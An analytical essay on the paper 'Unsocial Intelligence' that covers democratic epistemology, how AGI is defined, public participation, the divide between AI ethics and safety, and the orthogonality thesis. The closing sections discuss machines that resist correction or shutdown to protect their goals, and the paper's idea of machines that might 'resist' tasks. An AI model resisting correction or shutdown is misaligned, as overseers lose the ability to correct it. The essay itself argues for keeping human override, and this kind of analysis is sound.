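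Elizabeth Anderson developed the idea in "The Epistemology of Democracy" (2006), which compares Dewey's model with two others. One of these is the jury theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. Suppose that each voter has a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, independently of the rest. The chance that a majority of three voters is right is

3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648

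With 101 voters, the chance that the majority is right rises to about 98%. The theorem supports trusting large groups only when their members judge independently. If all the voters lack the same piece of information, they will tend to make the same mistake, and adding more voters like them will not help. This is a reason for caution about thousands of copies of one AI model.

Anderson prefers Dewey's model because it explains why democracies benefit from bringing together people who know different things, combining voting with discussion, and getting feedback through elections and protests so they can correct their mistakes.

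Her main example comes from the economist Bina Agarwal's research on community forestry groups in India and Nepal, which villagers set up to manage local forests and stop deforestation. Women were the main users of the forests because of how households divided the work. But many groups allowed only one member per household, a rule that didn't mention women but kept them out because custom made that member a man. The groups also often met when women had household tasks to do.

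Agarwal found that excluding women made the groups less efficient as well as less fair. Anderson's model explains why. The men who made the rules on using the forest used it less than the women did, so they lacked knowledge that the women had, and they could not have gained it by holding more votes among themselves. When a rule worked badly, the women noticed first, but they were not at the meetings where the group could have changed it.

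Festenstein notes in *Does Dewey have an epistemic argument for democracy* that this kind of defence has many critics. Some want to keep politics apart from questions of truth, and some egalitarians value democratic procedures for treating people as equals. An egalitarian could object that the women had a right to attend even if their knowledge would not have saved any trees. That seems correct, but it gives Blili-Hamelin and colleagues a second argument for inclusion. They may need it, since most people know nothing that would help to prove a theorem about fluids, though they do know about their own needs and what happens to them when a system goes wrong.

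A more serious limit of Dewey's method is that trial and error works only when a society can recover from its errors. A village that closes a forest path can reopen it next season, but some AI researchers fear mistakes that nobody could undo. Dewey's method needs additional safeguards for those.

### Can a definition be wrong?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also recommend applying the argument from inductive risk to definitions. For an ordinary claim, a simple formula captures the argument. Suppose a regulator must decide whether to accept that a chemical is safe. Let *p* be the probability that it is safe, *a* the harm from accepting the claim if it is false, and *r* the harm from rejecting it if it is true. Accepting the claim does less expected harm when

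(1 − *p*) × *a* < *p* × *r*, or equivalently *p* > *a*/(*a* + *r*)

If wrongly accepting the claim would do nine times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it, the regulator should be more than 90% sure before accepting it.

The formula is hard to apply to a definition because it needs a probability, *p*, and there is no probability that "AGI" really means outperforming people at paid work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that definitions may not be scientific claims in the usual sense, so they write about the evidence for accepting a definition. This doesn't help much, because it is still unclear what that evidence would show.

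The argument from inductive risk does work for claims that apply a definition. If a law required extra safety tests for any AGI, the claim "this system is not an AGI" could be false, and a regulator might reasonably demand strong evidence for it. People can judge the definition itself by its likely effects and call it harmful or useless without calling it false. That is enough to support the recommendation that social values should influence how people define AGI, without relying on inductive risk.

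"Unsocial Intelligence" does not settle how far definitions should vary. Elabbar writes in *Varying evidential standards as a matter of justice* that philosophers generally agree that standards of evidence depend partly on social values, but dispute whether scientific advisers should vary those standards or keep them fixed and high. Defining AGI raises a similar question. A definition made for one purpose serves that purpose better, but a fixed one lets people with different purposes check each other's claims.

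### Who should take part?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' main recommendation is participation. They base it on epistemic justice, which concerns whose knowledge people believe and who gets to shape shared concepts. For example, a poor understanding of what sexual harassment is harms women more than men, and can make it harder for women to make sense of their own experience. Definitions of AGI come mostly from people with power over the technology, and seldom from those it is more likely to harm. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also follow Alexandrova and Fabian, who argue that researchers on such value-laden subjects should get their values approved through a political process that includes everyone with a stake in the research.

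They support this with a comparison to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science for governments. Elabbar (2023), in *The curatorial view of assessment and the ethics of scientific advice*, likens IPCC authors to museum curators, who can display only a fraction of their collections. In one assessment, the final summary for policymakers reduced eight chapters on regional climate risks to a single table. Every cut involves a judgement about whose needs matter, even when everything that remains is true.

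Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite Elabbar's figure that 89% of government reviews of the IPCC's summary for policymakers come from developed nations. This supports their complaint about unequal influence, but it also suggests a problem with their remedy, because poorer governments can comment too and an invitation was evidently not enough. They may also need staff, money and time.

More recent work suggests that the problem persists and that the number of comments is only part of it. Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, use the IPCC's latest summary on reducing emissions to argue that reports can become biased when their authors come from the same countries as the governments commenting on them. IIED (2026), an environment and development institute, describes growing calls for the panel to make more use of Indigenous peoples' knowledge.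 Reviewing a finished draft would be a poor way to include that knowledge, because the authors have already chosen their evidence by then.

Elabbar also argues that openness about value choices does little for most people. Someone who doesn't understand carbon accounting can't work out from a disclosed assumption what a different one would have implied. Likewise with AGI, other researchers could recombine the ten scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published for GPT-5, but few members of the public could. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues conclude that transparency is desirable but not enough. That seems fair, though unions, journalists and campaign groups can often use technical disclosures on other people's behalf.

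Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point to elected representatives and citizens' assemblies as alternatives to referendums. In a citizens' assembly, a selected group of ordinary people debates an issue to inform public opinion and politicians.

"Unsocial Intelligence" is less clear about what such bodies should decide. It discusses participation in "defining future forms of AI", and mentions only in passing that people might also decide whether to pursue AGI at all. The case for public involvement is much stronger for the second question. Anyone who dislikes one definition of AGI can use another, but nobody can opt out in the same way from the effects of a technology that changes the job market. A definition needs public approval mainly when it binds people who did not choose it, as it would in a law that set safety duties for AGI developers. A legislature is the obvious place to settle such a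 definition.

Existing exercises in public input have mostly addressed narrower questions than these two. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from around the world to rank possible answers from its models. It compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how the models should behave. The two largely agreed, and OpenAI changed the document in some of the places where they did not. But OpenAI set the task and decided which changes to accept, and it did not ask participants whether it should build more capable models.

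Mona Sloane and colleagues warned about this kind of arrangement in 2020, arguing that participation is not a "design fix" for machine learning. A company can consult people, take their unpaid advice and advertise the consultation while keeping every important decision for itself. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite the warning but do not explain how their proposal would avoid the problem. Anderson's account suggests testing whether participants can reopen a decision once they see its results, which a single survey does not allow.

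Scale is another difficulty. Meg Young and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that participatory methods tend to be local, while companies build AI systems centrally and sell them around the world. The forestry groups had a known membership and a forest that everyone could inspect. A general-purpose model has users in nearly every country and affects people who never use it, so even listing those with a stake would be hard. Participation is more practical where a hospital, school or city decides whether to adopt a particular system, because the people affected are easier to find and can report what went wrong. But these local bodies have little say over which models companies train. The public depends on national legislatures and agreements between governments for that, and these are much less participatory than the methods Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend.

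## How have AI ethics and AI safety researchers received the paper?

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart were among the first to build on their own paper, "Unsocial Intelligence". With thirteen other researchers, they wrote *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025), a position paper for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They argue that a single overarching aim such as AGI makes it harder for the field to choose good goals, and they describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse.

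| Trap | The problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | A shared word makes people think they share a goal | News reports that repeat claims about AGI without asking what it means |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts produce claims that nobody can refute | Researchers who call a model's linking of objects to their visual context "imagination" |
| Presuming value-neutrality | People present political or ethical choices as technical ones | Proposals for a "universal" measure of intelligence |
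| Goal lottery | Incentives, circumstances or luck decide which goals researchers adopt | The race for top benchmark scores |
| Generality debt | Developers rely on a system's flexibility to put off decisions about its purpose | Papers that centre on "generality" but never define it |
| Normalised exclusion | Affected communities and other disciplines have little say over goals | A profit target as the test of AGI |

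In a podcast about the position paper, Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix that all the problems under "bad science" would exist without AGI, but that the vagueness of AGI made them much worse. One such problem is confusing exploratory research, which looks for patterns, with confirmatory research, which tests a prediction made in advance. A researcher who tries many things, finds a pattern and then reports it as a successful prediction has not tested anything. This mistake is easy to make with a target as vague as AGI, because almost any improvement can pass for progress.

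"Generality debt" is named after technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that create more work later. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues list eight things that "general" can mean, including handling many tasks, handling tasks absent from the training data and accepting many kinds of input. A model can improve in one of these respects without improving in the others, so a developer who promises only generality has not explained what the system will do.

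These examples make it plausible that the goal of AGI makes the problems worse, but the position paper does not measure the effect. A direct test would compare research that names AGI as its goal with similar research that does not, to see whose claims fail to replicate more often.

"Unsocial Intelligence" recommends that researchers set specific goals, pursue many of them by different routes, and involve more communities and disciplines in choosing them. For example, the field could spread its computing power across several research programmes instead of using most of it for AGI. The history of AI gives this some support. Researchers neglected deep learning, the method behind today's models, for decades, while industry put its money into expert systems, which follow hand-written rules.

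### Would a better definition be enough?

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues think that keeping AGI as a goal and defining it better would not go far enough. They admit that they cannot rule out this obvious reply to their critique, and they credit Morris and colleagues with separating disagreements about goals, predictions and risks.

They argue in part that people usually want AGI as one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. This is a good reason not to make AGI the goal of the whole field, but some researchers could still pursue it while others work on something else. A definition of AGI can also be specific. Later in 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues, a group that includes safety researchers, used psychometrics to produce one with ten separate scores.

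Their argument about hype is stronger, because it applies to good definitions as well as bad ones. The words "intelligence" and "generality" seem to suggest benefits for almost any need, so companies can use these associations to ask for money and power however carefully researchers define the terms. Margaret Mitchell, one of the sixteen, told Hendrix in March 2025 that organisations would soon announce AGI because of the money already invested in it. Brockman and Huang made their announcements in September 2026 without using any of the available definitions.

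If the field does need an overarching goal, the sixteen authors propose "supporting and benefiting human beings". This goal is at least as vague as AGI, and OpenAI's charter already promises that AGI will benefit all of humanity. They reply that researchers have established ways to find out whether a technology meets people's needs, and that democratic procedures can produce legitimate answers when people disagree about goals. This reply works fairly well for a particular product with known users. For a whole field, people would still have to decide whose needs come first, and the word "benefit" could hide their disagreement about that, just as "AGI" does.

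### Does the sequel contradict the first paper?

"Unsocial Intelligence" calls the variety of definitions of AGI "not a bug" but a feature of the subject. A year later, its authors complained about a lack of agreement, but they wrote in the position paper that contested topics are not "inherently problematic". They cited earlier work on privacy, which holds that disagreement about what privacy means is useful because it lets the concept adapt to new technology. Disagreement does harm when a shared word hides it. A minister might fund "AGI" in the hope of medical discoveries, for instance, while the company that receives the money is trying to replace office workers.

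So the two papers are consistent, but this answer supports a milder conclusion than the one in the sequel's title. If the problem is hidden disagreement, researchers can discuss it openly. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues concede in a footnote that Morris and colleagues have done so while still treating AGI as a goal. The case for giving up the goal therefore depends mostly on the argument about hype.

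Blili-Hamelin also spoke more favourably of AGI research than the paper's title suggests. He told Hendrix that many accounts of AGI had turned out to be "incredibly thoughtful". In the same conversation, Mitchell compared belief in AGI to religious belief and said that people pursuing it abandon rigorous science. The sixteen seem to agree more about what the field should do than about the quality of the work they criticise.

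### What later writers took from the paper

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) cites "Unsocial Intelligence" on the disagreement over AGI, but argues that the lack of a definition benefits investors and companies because it keeps the promise open-ended. "Deep hype" means overpromising about a future so distant and indefinite that almost nobody can check the promises now. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues instead see the disagreement as a legitimate conflict of values. Both views may be right, since companies can profit from confusion that began as a sincere dispute.

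Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) engage more closely with the philosophical argument in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*. They accept that intelligence is a thick concept and admit that their own label, "True Intelligence", is a term of praise. But they say that their five architectural conditions for it are not evaluative. One concerns whether a system can revise a single structure in its knowledge without retraining, which people can check by examining the system, whether or not they approve of it.

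Values can still affect which conditions go on the list, as they did in this proposal. Its "core directives", the built-in drives from which a system's other goals derive, originally included acquiring resources. Subasioglu and Subasioglu later recognised that this was dangerous and replaced it with a drive that stops once the system has enough. Both versions describe a system in neutral terms, but they chose the second because of the harm the first might do.

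The most practical use of the paper is in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, which offers public bodies a way to judge definitions of AGI. Its author, J. E. Aguilera Briones, scores definitions on matters such as measurability, then asks who wrote each one, who has an interest in the verdict, who certifies it and who may revise it. "Unsocial Intelligence" is treated as a boundary case because it sets no threshold that a system could pass or fail. Aguilera Briones calls this position "deflationary", which is confusing because Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use that word for definitions such as *Levels of AGI*. The classification is otherwise fair, since "Unsocial Intelligence" would give a regulator useful questions but no test for deciding whether a particular system was an AGI.

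Some citations are less reliable. In its chapter on AGI, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, cites the paper through a news article to support a claim that AI cannot create and can only recombine what people have made. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues neither make this claim nor rely on it. The institute cites the 2025 sequel more accurately, for the phrase "supercharging bad science".

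### Why a reply from AI safety would be unusual

AI ethics and AI safety researchers seldom engage with each other's work. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers up to July 2025. About half came from the ethics conferences FAccT and AIES, where "Unsocial Intelligence" appeared, and the rest came from safety researchers and laboratories. They used a language model to score each available paper on how much it engaged with the other field and how much it combined the concerns of both.

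On these scores, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged from the other field. Of the remaining 163, 72 had common ground with the other field but little exchange with it, 59 tried to connect the two fields' problems, and 32 were openly confrontational. The confrontational papers came disproportionately from ethics, and the connecting ones disproportionately from safety.

The result is stronger evidence that the two fields work separately than that they are hostile to each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but a paper gets the lowest engagement score just for never mentioning the other field. Someone studying bias in loan decisions may have no reason to discuss whether future systems will deceive their developers.

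In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) analysed co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either the safety or the ethics community, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two. The division is less complete than the 83.1% figure suggests, however. Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by keywords, and 51% of the authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields.

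Although neither study counts citations, both help explain how safety researchers could fail to respond to a paper at an ethics conference, even when it discusses ideas they use.

### Indirect answers from safety writing

Several arguments bear on "Unsocial Intelligence" although they were not made in reply to it. Roytburg and Miller describe a common engineering complaint that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to guide model design. The complaint applies to some of the paper's recommendations, including its call for participation, but it assumes that the advice is meant only for engineers.

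The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that the case for taking advanced AI seriously can rest on specific capacities, without a shared notion of intelligence. If each AI system could design a successor that was better at designing AI systems, people could worry about where this would lead without agreeing on whether any of the systems was intelligent. The same is true of a system that can break into computer networks or design a pathogen.

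Arguments about risk that name specific capacities instead of relying on AGI avoid most of the criticism in "Unsocial Intelligence". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could reply that someone still has to choose which capacities to watch, and that the choice depends partly on which harms seem most important. They could also welcome the argument, because if safety researchers can do their work by naming capacities, those researchers lose little by giving up AGI as a goal. Naming capacities is also the kind of specificity that the sequel recommends. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* similarly notes that alignment research on how systems behave "proceeds without the label".

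In June 2026 the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared progress towards AGI to driving to the San Francisco Bay Area. Drivers can disagree about where the Bay Area begins and still know that they are getting closer to it.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could answer that different definitions of AGI lead research in different directions. A company that wants AGI to do paid work might improve its models' office skills, while a researcher who defines intelligence as efficient learning might look for a different design. Whether they do is partly a factual question, and some of the evidence favours Irving. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, seven of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues measured improved and none got worse. But the ability to store new memories stayed at zero, so progress would have looked much smaller under a definition centred on learning. The car comparison also assumes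 that everyone in the car wants to go to the Bay Area, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues most want the public to discuss whether they do.

### The instrumentality and orthogonality theses

The part of "Unsocial Intelligence" closest to safety research concerns the instrumentality thesis, which treats intelligence purely as skill at reaching goals. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote two well-known versions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell considers a machine intelligent to the extent that people can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Neither definition requires the goals to be good, so Nick Bostrom's hypothetical machine whose only goal is to fill the world with paperclips could be extremely intelligent under both.

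In a footnote, "Unsocial Intelligence" equates the instrumentality thesis with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any degree of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. The two are related, but the instrumentality thesis is about what intelligence is, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about what kinds of agent are possible.

A standard model of decision-making shows how they are connected. An agent gives each action *a* an expected utility and picks the action with the highest:

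EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*)

Here *s* is a possible outcome, P(*s* | *a*) is the agent's estimate of the probability that action *a* produces it, and U(*s*) is the value the agent's goal places on it. On the instrumental definition, a more intelligent agent makes better estimates and finds better actions. One machine's U might count paperclips and another's might count patients cured, even though both estimate and search in the same way. Nothing in the formula makes U more humane as P becomes more accurate.

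This makes orthogonality plausible as a claim about what is possible in principle. It does not show how often capable systems will have bad goals in practice, because developers usually train abilities and goals together.

A philosopher could accept the instrumental definition and still reject orthogonality, because they might hold that any sufficiently good reasoner would discover what is right and want to do it. The reverse is also possible. Someone who thinks real intelligence includes good judgement about goals could refuse to call the paperclip machine intelligent, but the machine would be just as dangerous. A safety researcher could replace "intelligence" in Bostrom's thesis with "skill at reaching goals" and have the same reason to worry.

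Redefining intelligence therefore does not remove the risk from capable systems with bad goals, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not say that it would. They argue that researchers who think of intelligence only as a means to given ends may choose to build machines that serve their designers' goals very well but cannot question those goals.

### Should machines be able to object?

As an alternative, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues imagine machines "able to dissent about final goals". Such a machine could judge for itself whether a task was worthwhile and, if not, decide "how or whether to resist". They call the choice between these futures a question of values, but their preference is fairly clear, since they describe the other option as "completely subservient" machines.

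Safety researchers often want systems that accept correction, so that the people responsible can stop them, retrain them or change their goals. Subasioglu and Subasioglu explain that an agent with almost any final goal has a reason to keep itself running and to resist changes to that goal, because otherwise it is less likely to achieve it. The paperclip machine would object to correction too, and perhaps argue its case well. A machine's ability to dissent is useful only if its judgement is good, which developers cannot yet reliably confirm.

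The two aims conflict less if dissent stops short of resistance. A machine can dissent by declining to help with a fraud and explaining why, while still letting people switch it off. If it refuses by mistake, a task goes undone that someone else can usually do, but if it resists being switched off by mistake, people may lose the ability to correct it. "Unsocial Intelligence" does not draw this distinction, but its democratic argument gives a reason to. Dewey and Anderson value institutions that can notice and correct their errors, and a powerful machine that nobody could overrule would fail that standard as badly as an unaccountable company.

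It also matters who does the correcting. A machine that accepts every change its developer makes is safer in one respect, but it gives the developer more power, and the public may have as much reason to fear what the developer orders as what the machine does on its own. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want everyone whose rights a technology affects to be able to hold its decision-makers to account. An off switch that only the developer controls would not achieve that, but giving courts or regulators the power to order a shutdown would come closer.
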